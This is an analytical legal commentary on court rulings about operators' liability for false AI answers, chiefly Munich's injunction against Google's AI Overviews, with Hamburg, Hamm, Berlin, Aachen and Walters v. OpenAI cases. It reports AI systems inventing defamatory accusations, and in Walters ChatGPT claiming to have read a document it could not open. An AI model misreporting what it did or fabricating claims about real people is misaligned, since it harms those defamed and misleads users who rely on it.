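Another objection is that an assessment can be useful to readers even if a model wrote it. Earlier lecture notes from the University of Greifswald (2024) explain that even a strange opinion can contribute to public debate, and that fear of sanctions can stifle discussion. The commercial argument is also weak on its own, since *Der Spiegel* sells magazines and nobody concluded that its opinions deserved less protection. In the *Spiegel* case, the BGH also stressed that businesses must tolerate closer public scrutiny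 and wider criticism, which the Munich court did not mention.

Paragraph 63 probably did not decide the case, because the false supporting facts were by themselves a strong reason for a ban. It could decide a case where an overview draws a harsh conclusion from accurate facts. An AI operator might then lose over a sentence that a journalist could publish with the full protection of opinion. The court did not consider what happens if a person reads an AI's draft, agrees with it and publishes it. Its reasoning about the AI's lack of convictions would presumably no longer apply.

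### The two claims that failed

The publishers also wanted to stop Google from claiming that they worked with the debt collector named in the first overview. The court classified the claim as factual but did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google (paragraph 89). The publishers therefore had to provide credible evidence that the claim was false, but their sworn statement did not address it.

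Neither side had proved whether the shop worked with a debt collector or whether it answered letters. Google won on the debt collector and lost on the letters because the shop had the burden of proof on the first claim and Google had it on the second. Putting the burden on the shop is a reasonable starting point, since many reputable companies use debt collectors. But the claim appeared in a list headed "Features of the alleged scam", and the judges had said earlier that context helps to determine meaning. They might have asked whether working with a debt collector sounds worse in such a list than it does alone.

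The second failed claim is harder to understand. In paragraph 91, the court held that the statement appeared in neither overview, but the first overview, as LG München I reproduces it, ended with nearly the same words:

| | German wording | English |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first overview | "eine bekannte Masche handelt, die auf unseriöse Weise Abonnements verkauft und Inkasso betreibt" | a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and runs debt collection |
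| Statement the publishers wanted banned | "auf unseriöse Weise Abonnements verkaufen und Inkasso betreiben" | sell subscriptions in a dubious way and run debt collection |

The same closing sentence begins with a warning to readers who have dealings with Verlagshaus24. The judgment does not explain how this warning fits with paragraph 91, and PPC Land repeats the court's finding without mentioning the sentence. Elsewhere, the judges did not require identical wording. They banned the claim that the publishing house could not be reached by telephone, although the overview had called it "hardly" reachable.

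If the judges had found the claim in the overview, their reasoning about the scam accusation would have supported a ban, because "dubious" is also an evaluation based on the false connection. The publishers probably lose little in practice, since the order already forbids Google to accuse them of dubious business practices.

The court found no explicit statement, so it asked whether the text implied one. German law allows a ban on an implied claim only if the claim is factual and readers cannot avoid inferring it. Otherwise, speakers would have to foresee and reject every inference readers might make. An evaluation that readers form for themselves remains protected. An overview could therefore list accurate facts about a shop's debt collector, former names and overdue deliveries without calling the shop dubious, and the shop could not obtain a ban merely because many readers concluded on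 their own that it was.

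## What the order requires of Google and where the appeal stands

The order forbids Google to assert or spread certain statements about the two publishers, listed separately for each. Each list ends with the words "as shown below", in the translation by Munich Regional Court I, followed by pictures of the overviews. The publishing house's list bars Google from even writing that there are "indications" of scams there, a phrase from the second overview, which did not mention GeraMond. GeraMond's list lacks the phrase, but this will hardly matter, because a hint of fraud conveys much the same accusation.

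Google can choose how to keep the statements out of its overviews. The order does not require it to switch off AI Overviews, check every answer in advance, publish a correction or pay damages.

### Fines, detention and costs

If Google breaks the ban, the publishers can ask the Munich court to impose a fine of up to 250,000 euros per breach, which would go to the state, not the publishers. The court can also order detention of up to six months for members of Google's management, with a limit of two years in total, either directly or in place of a fine that the state cannot collect. These maximums are set by section 890 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, and courts copy them into most injunctions, so they do not show how serious the judges thought this case was.

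Even the maximum fine is negligible for a company Google's size, though courts can raise the amount if a party keeps breaking a ban. German courts can also treat closely connected acts as one breach, so a thousand people seeing the same false overview would not necessarily count as a thousand breaches.

Google pays 80 percent of the court fees and each publisher pays 10 percent. The Decoder described this as the split of the legal costs, but it applies only to the court fees. Google also pays 80 percent of what the publishers spent on lawyers, each publisher pays 10 percent of what Google spent, and the parties bear the rest themselves. This division roughly matches the result, since the publishers won on about four-fifths of the statements they challenged.

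### Whether a fine requires fault

The publishers did not have to show fault to obtain the ban (paragraph 31), but a fine for breaking it does require fault. The judgment does not mention this requirement, which comes from a 1966 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court. That decision held that a fine under section 890 is partly a punishment and that the constitution allows no punishment without guilt. Negligence by those in charge at Google would be enough, so a court deciding on a fine would ask whether they had taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

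If Google took every reasonable precaution and the model still produced the accusation, Google would have broken the ban but would not owe a fine. If it had merely hoped that the next summary would be better, it would have been negligent. Before imposing a fine, the court would therefore have to decide which precautions are reasonable for a generative system. The BGH made that question decisive for autocomplete in 2013, but the Munich court could largely avoid it when it granted the injunction.

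The publishers would also need full proof of the breach, whereas a credible claim was enough for the injunction. The text may be gone by the next search. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's report on a later case from Aachen, advises saving screenshots with the search term, date and time.

Enforcing the ban is risky for the publishers. Under section 945 of the same code, a party that enforces an injunction must compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to have been unjustified from the start. If Google lost money by complying and later won, it could try to recover that loss from the publishers.

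### Why the changed answer did not end the risk of repetition

Google argued that there was no risk of repetition because the disputed texts no longer appeared. German courts presume that someone who has infringed a right once will do so again, and stopping the conduct is normally not enough to rebut this presumption. The usual way to rebut it is to sign a declaration like the one the publishers had demanded in February.

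In paragraph 83 of LG München I, the judges accepted that the overviews varied and that the disputed versions were not appearing at the time. But Google had not signed a declaration and, by its own account, could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again.

The variability that Google cited therefore worked against it. A newspaper that deletes a false sentence from its website can be sure that the sentence won't reappear on its own. Google could only point to the latest output of a system that had produced three accusing versions in three weeks, the third of them eight days after the complaint.

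On this reasoning, an operator can hardly ever end a dispute just by showing that its generative system's answers have improved. Google still has good reason to be cautious about signing such declarations, because it would be promising to pay if the problem recurred in a system whose output it cannot fully predict.

### How far the ban reaches reworded answers

German courts extend a ban to conduct that is the same in its essential features, an approach known as the core theory (*Kerntheorie*). For statements, this mainly means other wordings with the same meaning. A ban on exact words would be of little use here because the model rarely writes the same sentence twice. However, a court may not punish Google for a statement that the original order did not cover in substance.

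Google objected that the application was too vague because it specified neither the search terms nor the underlying information (paragraph 14). The judges held that the reproduced overviews made the ban precise enough and that the ban did not need to specify a query (paragraph 22). It is therefore not limited to searches containing "Betrugsmasche". If someone asks whether Verlagshaus24 is trustworthy and gets the same accusation, Google has very probably broken the ban.

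The Aachen case shows why this matters. Pfitzer reports that AI Mode had confused a doctor with another professor, and that similar false texts appeared when the doctor searched again with additional terms.

No court has yet had to decide how far the Munich ban extends. These invented examples show where the limits probably lie:

| Possible later answer | Covered by the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
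| "Many people regard Verlagshaus24 as a rip-off" | Probably | Other words for the scam accusation |
| "Verlagshaus24 belongs to the same group" as one of the unrelated companies | Probably | Asserts a banned connection |
| "Customers often wait weeks for their magazines" | Probably not | Late delivery is on neither list |
| "Verlagshaus24 works with" the debt collector from the first overview | No | The court refused to ban this claim |
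| "One reviewer writes that nobody answered the telephone" | Unclear | Reports one customer's experience, but the ban also covers spreading a claim |
| "Do not confuse Verlagshaus24 with" a dubious company | Probably not | Denies the connection |
| The original accusation in AI Mode | Unclear | Same meaning, but the order refers to AI Overviews |

An overview about the lawsuit itself is also a difficult case, because it can hardly explain the ruling without repeating the accusations. It should not count as a breach, since readers would understand that the accusations were false, but a crude filter would still block it.

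### How Google could comply

#### Suppressing overviews

The safest method would be to show no overview for any search about the publishers. Google did something similar in January, when it removed overviews from some medical searches. Besides the query from the lawsuit, Google would have to block searches for both company names, common misspellings (the first overview misspelled GeraMond) and perhaps the twelve imprints. Even then, someone who asked more generally which magazine shops to avoid might still see the accusation.

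This method would also remove correct and useful overviews, including the later one that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with another company.

#### Blocking the banned statements

Google could instead check the model's answer against the list of banned statements before showing it to anyone. A search for particular words would miss paraphrases and might block the warning against confusion. A second model that compares meanings would work better, but it could catch only accusations already on the list, so it wouldn't protect the next company that Google's AI confuses with someone else.

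TCI Law infers from the changed overviews that Google was apparently able to stop the disputed statements. That may be true, but the new wording alone is weak evidence that Google had done anything, because the text had already changed between 20 and 26 January, before anyone complained.

#### Comparing each claim with its sources

The judges had a more general method in mind. In paragraphs 39 and 45, they held that Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on. Researchers who measure the reliability of AI answers already use software for this, which typically works as follows:

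1. A model splits the answer into individual claims and names the subject of each, so that "customers receive unexpected bills" becomes "customers of Verlagshaus24 receive unexpected bills".
2. The software looks for passages in the cited pages that concern the claim.
3. A model judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do not mention it.
4. An operator can then have unsupported claims deleted or rewritten before the answer appears.

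The first step would have been crucial in Munich. The accusation about telephone calls matched its source in almost everything except the name, so a checker that did not keep the name would have approved it.

Such checkers make mistakes. In the 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, reviewers disagreed with two of 100 verdicts. The overviews averaged about thirteen claims each. If the software misjudges 2 percent of claims, and its errors are independent, about 23 percent of overviews with thirteen claims will receive at least one wrong verdict. Because the sample was only 100 verdicts, the true error rate could be as high as 7 percent, which would raise that share to about 61 percent. Some of these errors would let an unsupported claim through, and others would delete a supported one.

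A checker that reads only short passages, as Oumi's did, is likely to delete more claims that the rest of the page supports. Reading full pages, as Xu and colleagues' software did, takes more computing for each search.

Checking sources would not by itself satisfy the order, since some of the banned accusations may have a basis in customer reviews. Google would also need to check against the list. But checking sources would protect companies that have never complained, which a list cannot do.

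#### Checking after a complaint

The Aachen judges thought a check would have been even simpler in their case. According to Pfitzer, they wrote that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This would be an easy first step. But models can accept complaints too readily, and a dishonest shop could exploit this to remove justified criticism. Google should therefore have the model check the objection against sources and pass doubtful cases to a person.

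#### Adding a disclaimer

TCI Law suggests a prominent disclaimer at the start of each overview as a quick first measure, because the Munich judges found no hint in the text that it might be unreliable. The firm doubts that Google's existing small print at the end of overviews is enough to limit its liability to cases where somebody has complained.

A disclaimer might help Google in a future case about another company, but it would probably not satisfy the existing order. The ban on repeating the scam accusation has no exception for answers that carry a notice.

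### How far the order reaches beyond Germany

Google wanted the court to limit any ban to Germany. The judges refused in paragraph 84, relying on the EU regulation on jurisdiction and the recognition of judgments. The regulation gave them jurisdiction over the cross-border dispute, and its Article 36 requires other member states to recognise their decision. Google therefore risks breaching the order if it shows the same accusation to someone in Vienna.

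This reasoning is brief and not entirely convincing. Recognition means an Austrian court must respect the order, but it does not settle whether the order covers overviews shown in Austria. A better reason would be that the publishers sued where their interests are centred, and EU case law lets a claimant seek protection there against all the harm from an online publication, not just the harm in one country.

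Recognition matters most in Ireland. The company that operates the search engine has its seat in Dublin, according to the LG Berlin II ruling. If Google refused to pay a fine, the German authorities could seek enforcement there once the amount was final.

The regulation does not bind countries outside the EU. A separate convention covers Switzerland, where people might also search for a German publisher. In the United States, a 2010 federal law bars courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that do not meet certain free-speech standards.

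The Munich judges did not say whether Google must suppress the statements worldwide. They applied German law partly because the texts were aimed mainly at German speakers (paragraph 27), and that reasoning makes a worldwide ban hard to justify. The question may matter little in practice, since few people outside German-speaking countries are likely to search for the shop.

### Google's response and the appeal

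On 11 June, Google told The Decoder that it was reviewing the decision, "which is not yet final". A day later, it announced that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company said that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors, not the foundational way AI Overviews displays web content" (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

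The first half of that explanation is partly right, because the invented connection was the court's main reason for treating the text as Google's own. But the judges also relied on how the overview structured and evaluated the results, and the feature normally does both. The phrase "displays web content" repeats the argument they had rejected. Google's position is also a little inconsistent. Its lawyers argued at the hearing that liability for such errors would make AI in search impossible, but it is harder to see why if the errors are so narrow.

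The injunction was enforceable immediately (paragraph 92), so Google has to comply with it even during an appeal.

It is unclear whether Google appealed. TCI Law notes that Google had one month to appeal and that nobody outside the case seemed to know whether it had. The month begins when the losing party receives the full written judgment, or at the latest five months after the court announces its decision. The court announced this decision on 28 May, so the last possible day to appeal was Monday 30 November. By December 2026, either Google had appealed in time or the injunction had become final.

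No decision by Munich's higher regional court has become public. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, listed the injunction as in force in late July and recorded no appeal. The official PDF of LG München I (2026), as stored on 31 August, listed the legal journals that had printed the judgment but no appeal court. The Bavarian database records a pending appeal for at least one other Munich judgment about AI, so the missing entry is evidence that there was no appeal, though weak evidence because such entries can lag. Pfitzer's article of 15 October still relied on the regional court's judgment and mentioned no later decision.

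Section 542(2) of the Code of Civil Procedure rules out a further appeal on points of law in injunction cases, so this case will not go to the Federal Court of Justice, contrary to reports that it will.

The publishers could still take the dispute to the Federal Court of Justice by bringing an ordinary lawsuit, but they already have their injunction and little reason to risk it. Under section 926, Google could ask the court to set the publishers a deadline for suing and have the injunction lifted if they missed it. Google might decide against this, because a defeat in the Federal Court of Justice would guide courts throughout Germany, whereas the present ruling binds only the parties. It could instead accept the injunction as a final settlement, which TCI Law points out would make an ordinary lawsuit unnecessary.

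A dispute over a fine could in principle also reach the Federal Court of Justice, but it would mainly concern what the ban covers and whether Google was at fault, not whether an AI Overview counts as Google's own statement. The court may address liability for AI answers sooner, in a case from Hamm that is already pending there.

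## How other German courts have ruled on AI answers

German courts have ruled on false statements by software both before and after the Munich case. Operators lost in Kiel, Hamburg, Hamm and Aachen, while Google won in Frankfurt and Berlin. The Berlin judgment came four days after the Munich ruling and described the same product in almost opposite terms.

### Kiel, Frankfurt and Hamburg

The oldest of these cases involved a business information portal rather than a chatbot. The portal's software had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. On 29 February 2024 the Kiel Regional Court (case 6 O 151/23) held the portal directly liable because it had deliberately chosen to let software answer users' queries. The Munich judges later reasoned similarly, writing that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users.

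On 10 September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed an application by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview about penis enlargement (case 2-06 O 271/25). PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the court did so because the text was "ultimately not false" when read in its complete context. The surgeons relied on antitrust law, which forbids a dominant company to obstruct other businesses unreasonably. The judges accepted that Google dominates the search market and that overviews can affect competition by reducing clicks to websites, a premise that Agarwal and Sen's experiment has since supported. They also thought it "entirely possible" that an objectively false overview could unreasonably obstruct other businesses.

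Google therefore won on the facts, but the court's legal reasoning went partly against it. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* presents the decision as giving companies a new way to defend themselves against false AI texts. One advantage is that a court might not have to decide whose statement the overview is, since the claim concerns Google's conduct as a dominant company. But such a claim works only against a dominant company, and a private person whom an AI falsely accuses of a crime could hardly use it.

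The Frankfurt judges read the overview as a whole, which need not conflict with Munich's rule about hurried readers. In the Munich case, the overview as a whole made the accusation, and only the linked pages could have raised doubts about it. Together, the two decisions suggest that a qualification inside the answer matters much more than one on a linked page.

Thirteen days after the Frankfurt decision, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled against the operator of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 6 August 2025, Grok had replied to a German user on the social network X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. According to one entry, the campaign group Campact got a high share of its money from federal funds. The published order, LG Hamburg (2025), case number 324 O 461/25, omits the name of the association that applied for the injunction,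 but it was evidently Campact, because the judges discuss "federal funds" and only the Campact entry mentions them.

The association based its claim on its personality right, the counterpart of the right the Munich publishers relied on. It denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging, the operator had to make its truth credible, as Google had to for several accusations in Munich. The operator had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on the point. The court therefore called the claim "procedurally" untrue, meaning that it treated the claim as false for the purposes of the case. (The legal database beck-online prints an AI-generated summary above the order, in which that qualification has disappeared and the court simply finds the claim untrue.)

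The judges dealt with the AI in three short paragraphs. They held that it made no difference that a machine had written the post, because users of X would not discount the account's statements for that reason. Users would instead give them particular weight, because Grok itself described its statements as based on facts. They also found that the operator had "at least" made the statements its own by presenting them on the account.

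The court did not discuss the Federal Court of Justice's recommendation to be cautious about treating other people's content as adopted. This matters less here than it would for a search engine, because a reply on X appears under the name of the account that posts it and looks as if the account holder wrote it. Grok's list ended with a vague reference to a television news programme and parliamentary reports as its sources, but the court gave this no weight.

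The LG Hamburg order is the clearest example of a court holding an operator's own statements about reliability against it. An operator that advertises its AI as factual but also warns of possible mistakes would have to expect a court to consider both statements. The order mentions no such warning, so the judges did not have to weigh the two against each other. The database lists the order's finality as unknown.

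### The clinic chatbot in Hamm

In the next case, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the cosmetic treatment provider Aesthetify over answers from the chatbot on its own website. Aesthetify's managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", both work there as doctors, but neither has qualified as a specialist in plastic surgery. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot whether they were such specialists, and it answered yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", but neither specialist title exists. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

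Aesthetify's website had never called the two directors specialists, but it had at some point advertised that other doctors employed at the firm were specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. The chatbot may have attributed a colleague's title to the directors, much as Google's model attributed another company's reputation to Verlagshaus24. Aesthetify argued that nobody could establish whether the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these had caused the answers.

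The Higher Regional Court in Hamm heard the case on 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25) and ruled for the association on every point. It applied unfair competition law, which bans misleading statements about a business's qualifications if they could influence customers. The association therefore had to show that the chatbot's answers were the firm's own conduct. Aesthetify denied this, arguing that the chatbot worked autonomously using statistical probabilities, that an outside company had built it, and that its training material contained nothing false about the directors.

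The Hamm judges relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from users' answers. The Federal Court had treated each contract as the work of the company behind the software, although no person took part in producing it. The Hamm judges conceded that the contract software used passages written by people and that the chatbot might not, but they considered this unimportant because both programs handled each query without human involvement. They treated the chatbot's answer as the firm's own because the firm had decided to use the chatbot, even though nobody there had decided on the individual answer.

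After the complaint, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once, then instructed the model to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* (medical specialist) and added a filter that suppressed the word in its answers. The judges also took this quick repair as proof that the firm had sufficient control.

This argument is stronger against a clinic than against Google. A clinic has to protect only a limited set of facts about itself, and here filtering a single word was enough. Google's model writes about millions of companies and people, and the next false answer will be about someone else. The argument based on the decision to use the chatbot, however, applies to Google unchanged.

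Like Google in Munich, Aesthetify also argued that users know AI answers are prone to error. It said they would in any case look at the doctor's profile on its own website, which was correct. The argument failed, even though it was stronger than Google's: the correct information was on the same site as the chatbot, whereas Google's link led to an article about somebody else. The facts set out in the judgment include no warning beside the chatbot.

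The Hamm ruling is also the best evidence that an operator can be liable before anyone complains. The association sent its first letter on 10 April, a week after the answers, and the firm reacted immediately. The firm still lost, because the false answers had already broken the law and it refused to sign the usual declaration. It also had to pay 260 euros towards the cost of the letter. The Munich court had left open whether Google's duty to check began only once someone complained.

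The Hamm judgment is not final, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That court will probably have to consider whether a chatbot's answer counts as the conduct of the company using it. The case concerns a company whose chatbot told potential patients about the company's own doctors, so the court may have no reason to mention search engines.

### The perfume case in Berlin

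The strongest support for Google's position is the LG Berlin II judgment of 1 June 2026 (case 52 O 62/26 eV). It does not mention the Munich ruling, which came four days earlier.

The claimant belongs to a perfume and cosmetics group that sells well-known brands through selected retailers. It objected to AI answers about *Duftzwillinge* ("scent twins"), cheaper perfumes that imitate the smell of famous ones. When users asked Google for scent twins, either in general or of a particular brand, AI Overviews and AI Mode explained the term, listed products and sellers, and linked to the sellers' websites. Google also showed ads for both the branded perfumes and imitations above some of the overviews. The group wanted to stop Google from using its brand names in this way. It did not base its case on facts invented by the AI.

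EU trademark law applies only to someone who uses the mark. According to the EU Court of Justice, this requires active conduct and control over the use, and the mark must form part of the company's own commercial communication. Providing the technical means for others to use a mark is not enough, even if the company is paid for it. In 2010 the court therefore held that advertisers, not Google, used the marks in Google's keyword advertising. But in 2022, in a case about Louboutin shoes on Amazon, it held that a platform selling its own goods alongside those of other traders may itself be using a mark if a reasonable customer could think that the platform is the seller.

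The perfume group made much the same points about authorship as the publishers in Munich. It argued that Google's AI wrote new texts, and that Google controlled the algorithms and placed the results prominently on its own page. It added that users would take the texts for Google's because Google neither distanced itself from them nor marked them as other people's statements.

The Berlin judges disagreed on each point (paragraphs 41 to 43). In their view, Google did not present the texts as its own content, adopt them or visibly take responsibility for them. They thought a normally informed and reasonably attentive user would recognise a new format for search results, understand that the AI summarises relevant results, and not expect Google to write its own content. They inferred this from the many links, snippets and preview images, and from the overview's position above the ordinary results.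 The argument from position applies only to AI Overviews, because an AI Mode answer does not appear above a results page.

The Berlin judges held that Google did not need to distance itself from the content, even if the AI did not expressly refer to its source. On this view, a disclaimer would be unnecessary. The links and the public's general understanding of AI, which did not protect Google in Munich, were enough in Berlin without any warning.

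The judges also found that Google did not determine what the answers contained. They said the content depended on which published information matched the query, and that Google had no influence on the choice of sources. Taken generally, this is hard to accept, since Google's own systems decide which pages are relevant. The judges seem to have meant something narrower, because they added that nothing suggested that Google favored the websites of its advertising customers.

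The court rejected the remaining claims. Advertisements above an overview did not make the overview Google's commercial communication, for the same reason as in the 2010 decision. The group could not rely on unfair competition law either, because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete. Google earned nothing from the links in the answers, and any benefit to the sellers of imitations was a side effect.

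#### Whether Berlin contradicts Munich

Commentators disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. The law firm SKW Schwarz sees no necessary contradiction. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comment from the law firm Grünecker, finds "markedly different views" of the search engine's role. It prefers the Berlin court's view because it considers that view closer to the traditional European distinction between those who supply content and those who pass it on.

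Grünecker are right about the courts' reasoning. The Munich court held that only Google could influence the algorithms, and it treated the AI answer as a self-contained statement. The Berlin court saw a new search format whose content is decided by other people's web pages. It used the phrase *zu eigen machen*, the test for adopted content on which the Munich case partly turned, but reached the opposite conclusion. The Berlin judges were describing how the two features work in general, so the passage cannot be dismissed as applying only to the perfume dispute.

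The results are nevertheless compatible, because the Berlin judges did not need to decide whether the AI answers were Google's own words. A consumer magazine that compares imitation perfumes writes its own text and can be sued for libel if it invents something about a manufacturer, but it does not use the perfume brands to sell its own goods. The Berlin court could have accepted that the AI answers were Google's own words and still dismissed the trademark claim, because no user would connect Google with the perfumes. It said something close to this in paragraph 46, where it called such a connection far-fetched. An appeal court could likewise accept everything the Munich judges said about authorship and still reject the perfume group's claim.

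In setting out the facts, the Berlin judges described the linked pages as containing the information that the overviews summarised (paragraph 6), whereas in Munich the central accusation appeared on no linked page. The Berlin court's hypothetical user, who understands that an AI "summarises relevant content", would therefore have been right about the perfumes but wrong about Verlagshaus24. The court also remarked that an answer would count as a summary even without a reference to its source, but this is difficult to extend to invented claims, which have no source. Earlier measurements of AI Overviews found unsupported claims often enough that a court should not assume the text matches the linked pages.

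According to SKW Schwarz, the Berlin court stressed that each statement in the overview was backed by a link to the corresponding search result. The judgment itself mentions only "numerous" links. The court did not examine them statement by statement, probably because the perfume group had expressly challenged the naming of its brands regardless of where the information came from.

The queries may have influenced how the judges saw the answers. Someone who asks for scent twins wants a list of products, and a list with links to shops resembles what search engines have always provided. Someone who searches for a shop's name together with the word for a scam wants to know whether the shop is fraudulent, and an answer to that question is harder to regard as a search result in a new format.

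Even on trademarks, the Berlin ruling leaves open whether Google is liable if it ignores infringements by others after learning of them. The group had sent Google a warning letter without success, but it made clear three times during the proceedings that it was not accusing Google of this (paragraph 33). A trademark owner could still try that argument, but would then have to identify the infringing pages, which the group did not have to do.

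A win for the perfume group would also have covered less territory than the publishers' win in Munich. The EU's trademark regulation restricted the Berlin court to acts in Germany because Google has its seat in Ireland, whereas the Munich judges refused to limit their ban to Germany. The perfume group could appeal to Berlin's higher regional court, the Kammergericht, but whether it did is unclear.

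Grünecker also find support for the Berlin ruling in the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which does not treat the provider of a general-purpose model as the author of everything the model generates. This argument is weak because the code is not binding, as Grünecker acknowledge, and it concerns transparency and risk management, not liability for defamation.

### The doctor in Aachen

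On 24 September 2026 the Aachen Regional Court (case 8 O 268/26) followed the Munich ruling and extended its reasoning to AI Mode. The applicant was a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until that summer. On 28 August a colleague told him what came up in a search for his name together with *Freistellung*, the German term for releasing an employee from work.

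According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), AI Mode claimed, in what read like a factual report, that the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job over it, received a suspended prison sentence for sexual coercion and then collected a six-figure settlement. None of it was true of him. The AI had apparently attached his name to the history of another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles linked as sources did not name the doctor.

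He wrote to Google on the day he found out and explained the mistake, but Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter of 15 September had no effect either. Nine days later, the court banned the three versions he had challenged. *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, an account by the law firm Löffel Abrar, reports that the judges did so without hearing Google first. They considered the matter urgent because an unlimited number of people could call up the answers, which could considerably damage the doctor's professional reputation.

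The falsehood was easier to prove than in Munich because the statements were plainly factual and the doctor provided a sworn statement. Pfitzer also reports that the judges already knew the criminal case had been against another man.

The Aachen judges expressly relied on the Munich ruling when deciding whether Google was responsible. They held that AI Mode, too, produced new statements, and that Google was responsible for these and could compare them with their sources. Both law firms report that the court held Google liable as a *Störer* (interferer) but did not specify whether it meant a direct or an indirect one.

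Comparing the answer with its sources would have been slightly less conclusive than in Munich, where the article about the telephone calls named the company it was warning about. German newspapers often leave out the names of people accused of crimes, so an article that doesn't name the doctor could still be about him. A comparison would have shown that the sources didn't support the link between him and the conviction, but it might not have shown that the link was false. That is presumably why the judges also expected Google to give its AI the doctor's own objections.

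Pfitzer opens his article by asking whether a search engine operator can simply point to the fallibility of its technology. He reports no answer from the Aachen judges, who decided without giving Google a hearing at which it could have raised that argument. He does report that they relied on Google's knowledge of the error, since the doctor had told the company about it twice and it had actively refused to do anything. The order is therefore good evidence that fallible technology does not excuse an operator that ignores a specific and correct complaint. It is little evidence of how a court would treat an operator that warns its users clearly and corrects errors as soon as it hears of them.

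The order is provisional. Google can still object, and the law sets no deadline for doing so. If Google objects, the Aachen court would have to hold a hearing and decide again.

### What explains the different results

These are the five decisions on generative AI, leaving out Munich and the older software in Kiel:

| Court | Disputed output | Relation to sources | Legal basis | Result | Status |
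|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | AI Overview on a medical procedure | Court found the text not false in context | Antitrust | Google won | Unclear |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Grok's claim about state funding | Operator offered no evidence for it | Personality right | Operator lost | Unclear |
| Hamm, May 2026 | Clinic chatbot's invented titles | Clinic's website had never given the directors such titles | Unfair competition | Clinic lost | Appeal to the Federal Court of Justice |
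| Berlin, June 2026 | AI Overview and AI Mode on perfume imitations | Summarised linked pages | Trademark and unfair competition | Google won | Unclear |
| Aachen, September 2026 | AI Mode on a doctor | Linked articles did not name him | Personality right | Google lost | Provisional |

The rulings correlate most closely with whether the AI's output was true. Operators lost whenever the court treated the AI's statement as false, and won when the text was accurate in context or reproduced what other websites offered. It is also hard to argue that someone else is the author of a statement the AI invented. In the Munich, Hamm and Aachen cases, the query suggested the false answer, by putting a name beside an accusation or by asking whether the doctors were specialists, and the AI confirmed it.

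The outcomes match the legal basis of the claims almost as well as they match whether the AI invented content. All the claims based on personality rights succeeded at least in part, while the antitrust and trademark claims failed. Personality rights protect people and companies against false statements, so cases about invented content tend to be brought under them. With so few decisions, it is therefore impossible to tell which factor determined the results. A dispute over an AI answer that accurately repeats a libellous web page would help to separate the two factors. So would a trademark case in which the AI invents a claim, for instance that a perfume house makes the cheap imitation of its own perfume.

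Whether the operator had received a complaint mattered less to the outcome than Google's defence in Munich would suggest. Google won in Berlin even though it had received a letter there too, while Aesthetify lost although it had received none when its chatbot gave the false answers. The complaint did matter in Aachen, where Google knew the facts and refused to act. Grünecker had suggested in June that Munich's remarks about checking an answer after a complaint might affect search engines more than the question of authorship would. The Aachen case supports this, since a company that rejects a correct complaint is in a weak position whether or not it counts as the answer's author.

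The courts disagree most about what users understand. The Berlin court expected users to understand the format without any notice. The Hamburg court expected them to believe an AI that called itself factual, and in Hamm, Aesthetify argued unsuccessfully that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the courts considered different kinds of knowledge. The Berlin judges asked whether users realise that the information comes from other websites. Someone can know that and still be unable to tell, from the answer alone, that the website was about a different doctor.

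## How courts and regulators outside Germany treat disclaimers

None of the German rulings decided whether a clear on-screen warning would have changed the outcome. A court in the US state of Georgia came closer to deciding this on 19 May 2025, when it dismissed a defamation claim over an answer that ChatGPT had invented. The user who received the answer had seen several warnings that the chatbot might be wrong.

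### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two American radio shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits the website AmmoLand.com, wanted a summary of a new lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board Riehl sat, had just sued the attorney general of Washington State. The most detailed account of what followed is OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which is a party's brief but works from the chat logs:

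1. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly.
2. He started a new chat and pasted only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents.
3. He entered the link again. ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation.
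4. He asked once more whether it could read the link. It answered yes, and now named Walters as the defendant.

In *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) adds that ChatGPT supplied the full text of a complaint against him in a nonexistent case. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

Riehl had agreed to OpenAI's terms of use twice, the second time on the day of the chat. The terms warned that output might not accurately reflect real people and advised users to check it. Throughout the chat, a line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

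The chatbot also gave two more specific warnings, but they were less useful than they look in summaries of the case. The first was that it could not open the link, but it then stated that it had read the document. The second, that its knowledge ended in September 2021, came only after the accusation, when Riehl asked for news reports. When he later objected, ChatGPT still responded that the complaint appeared to be genuine.

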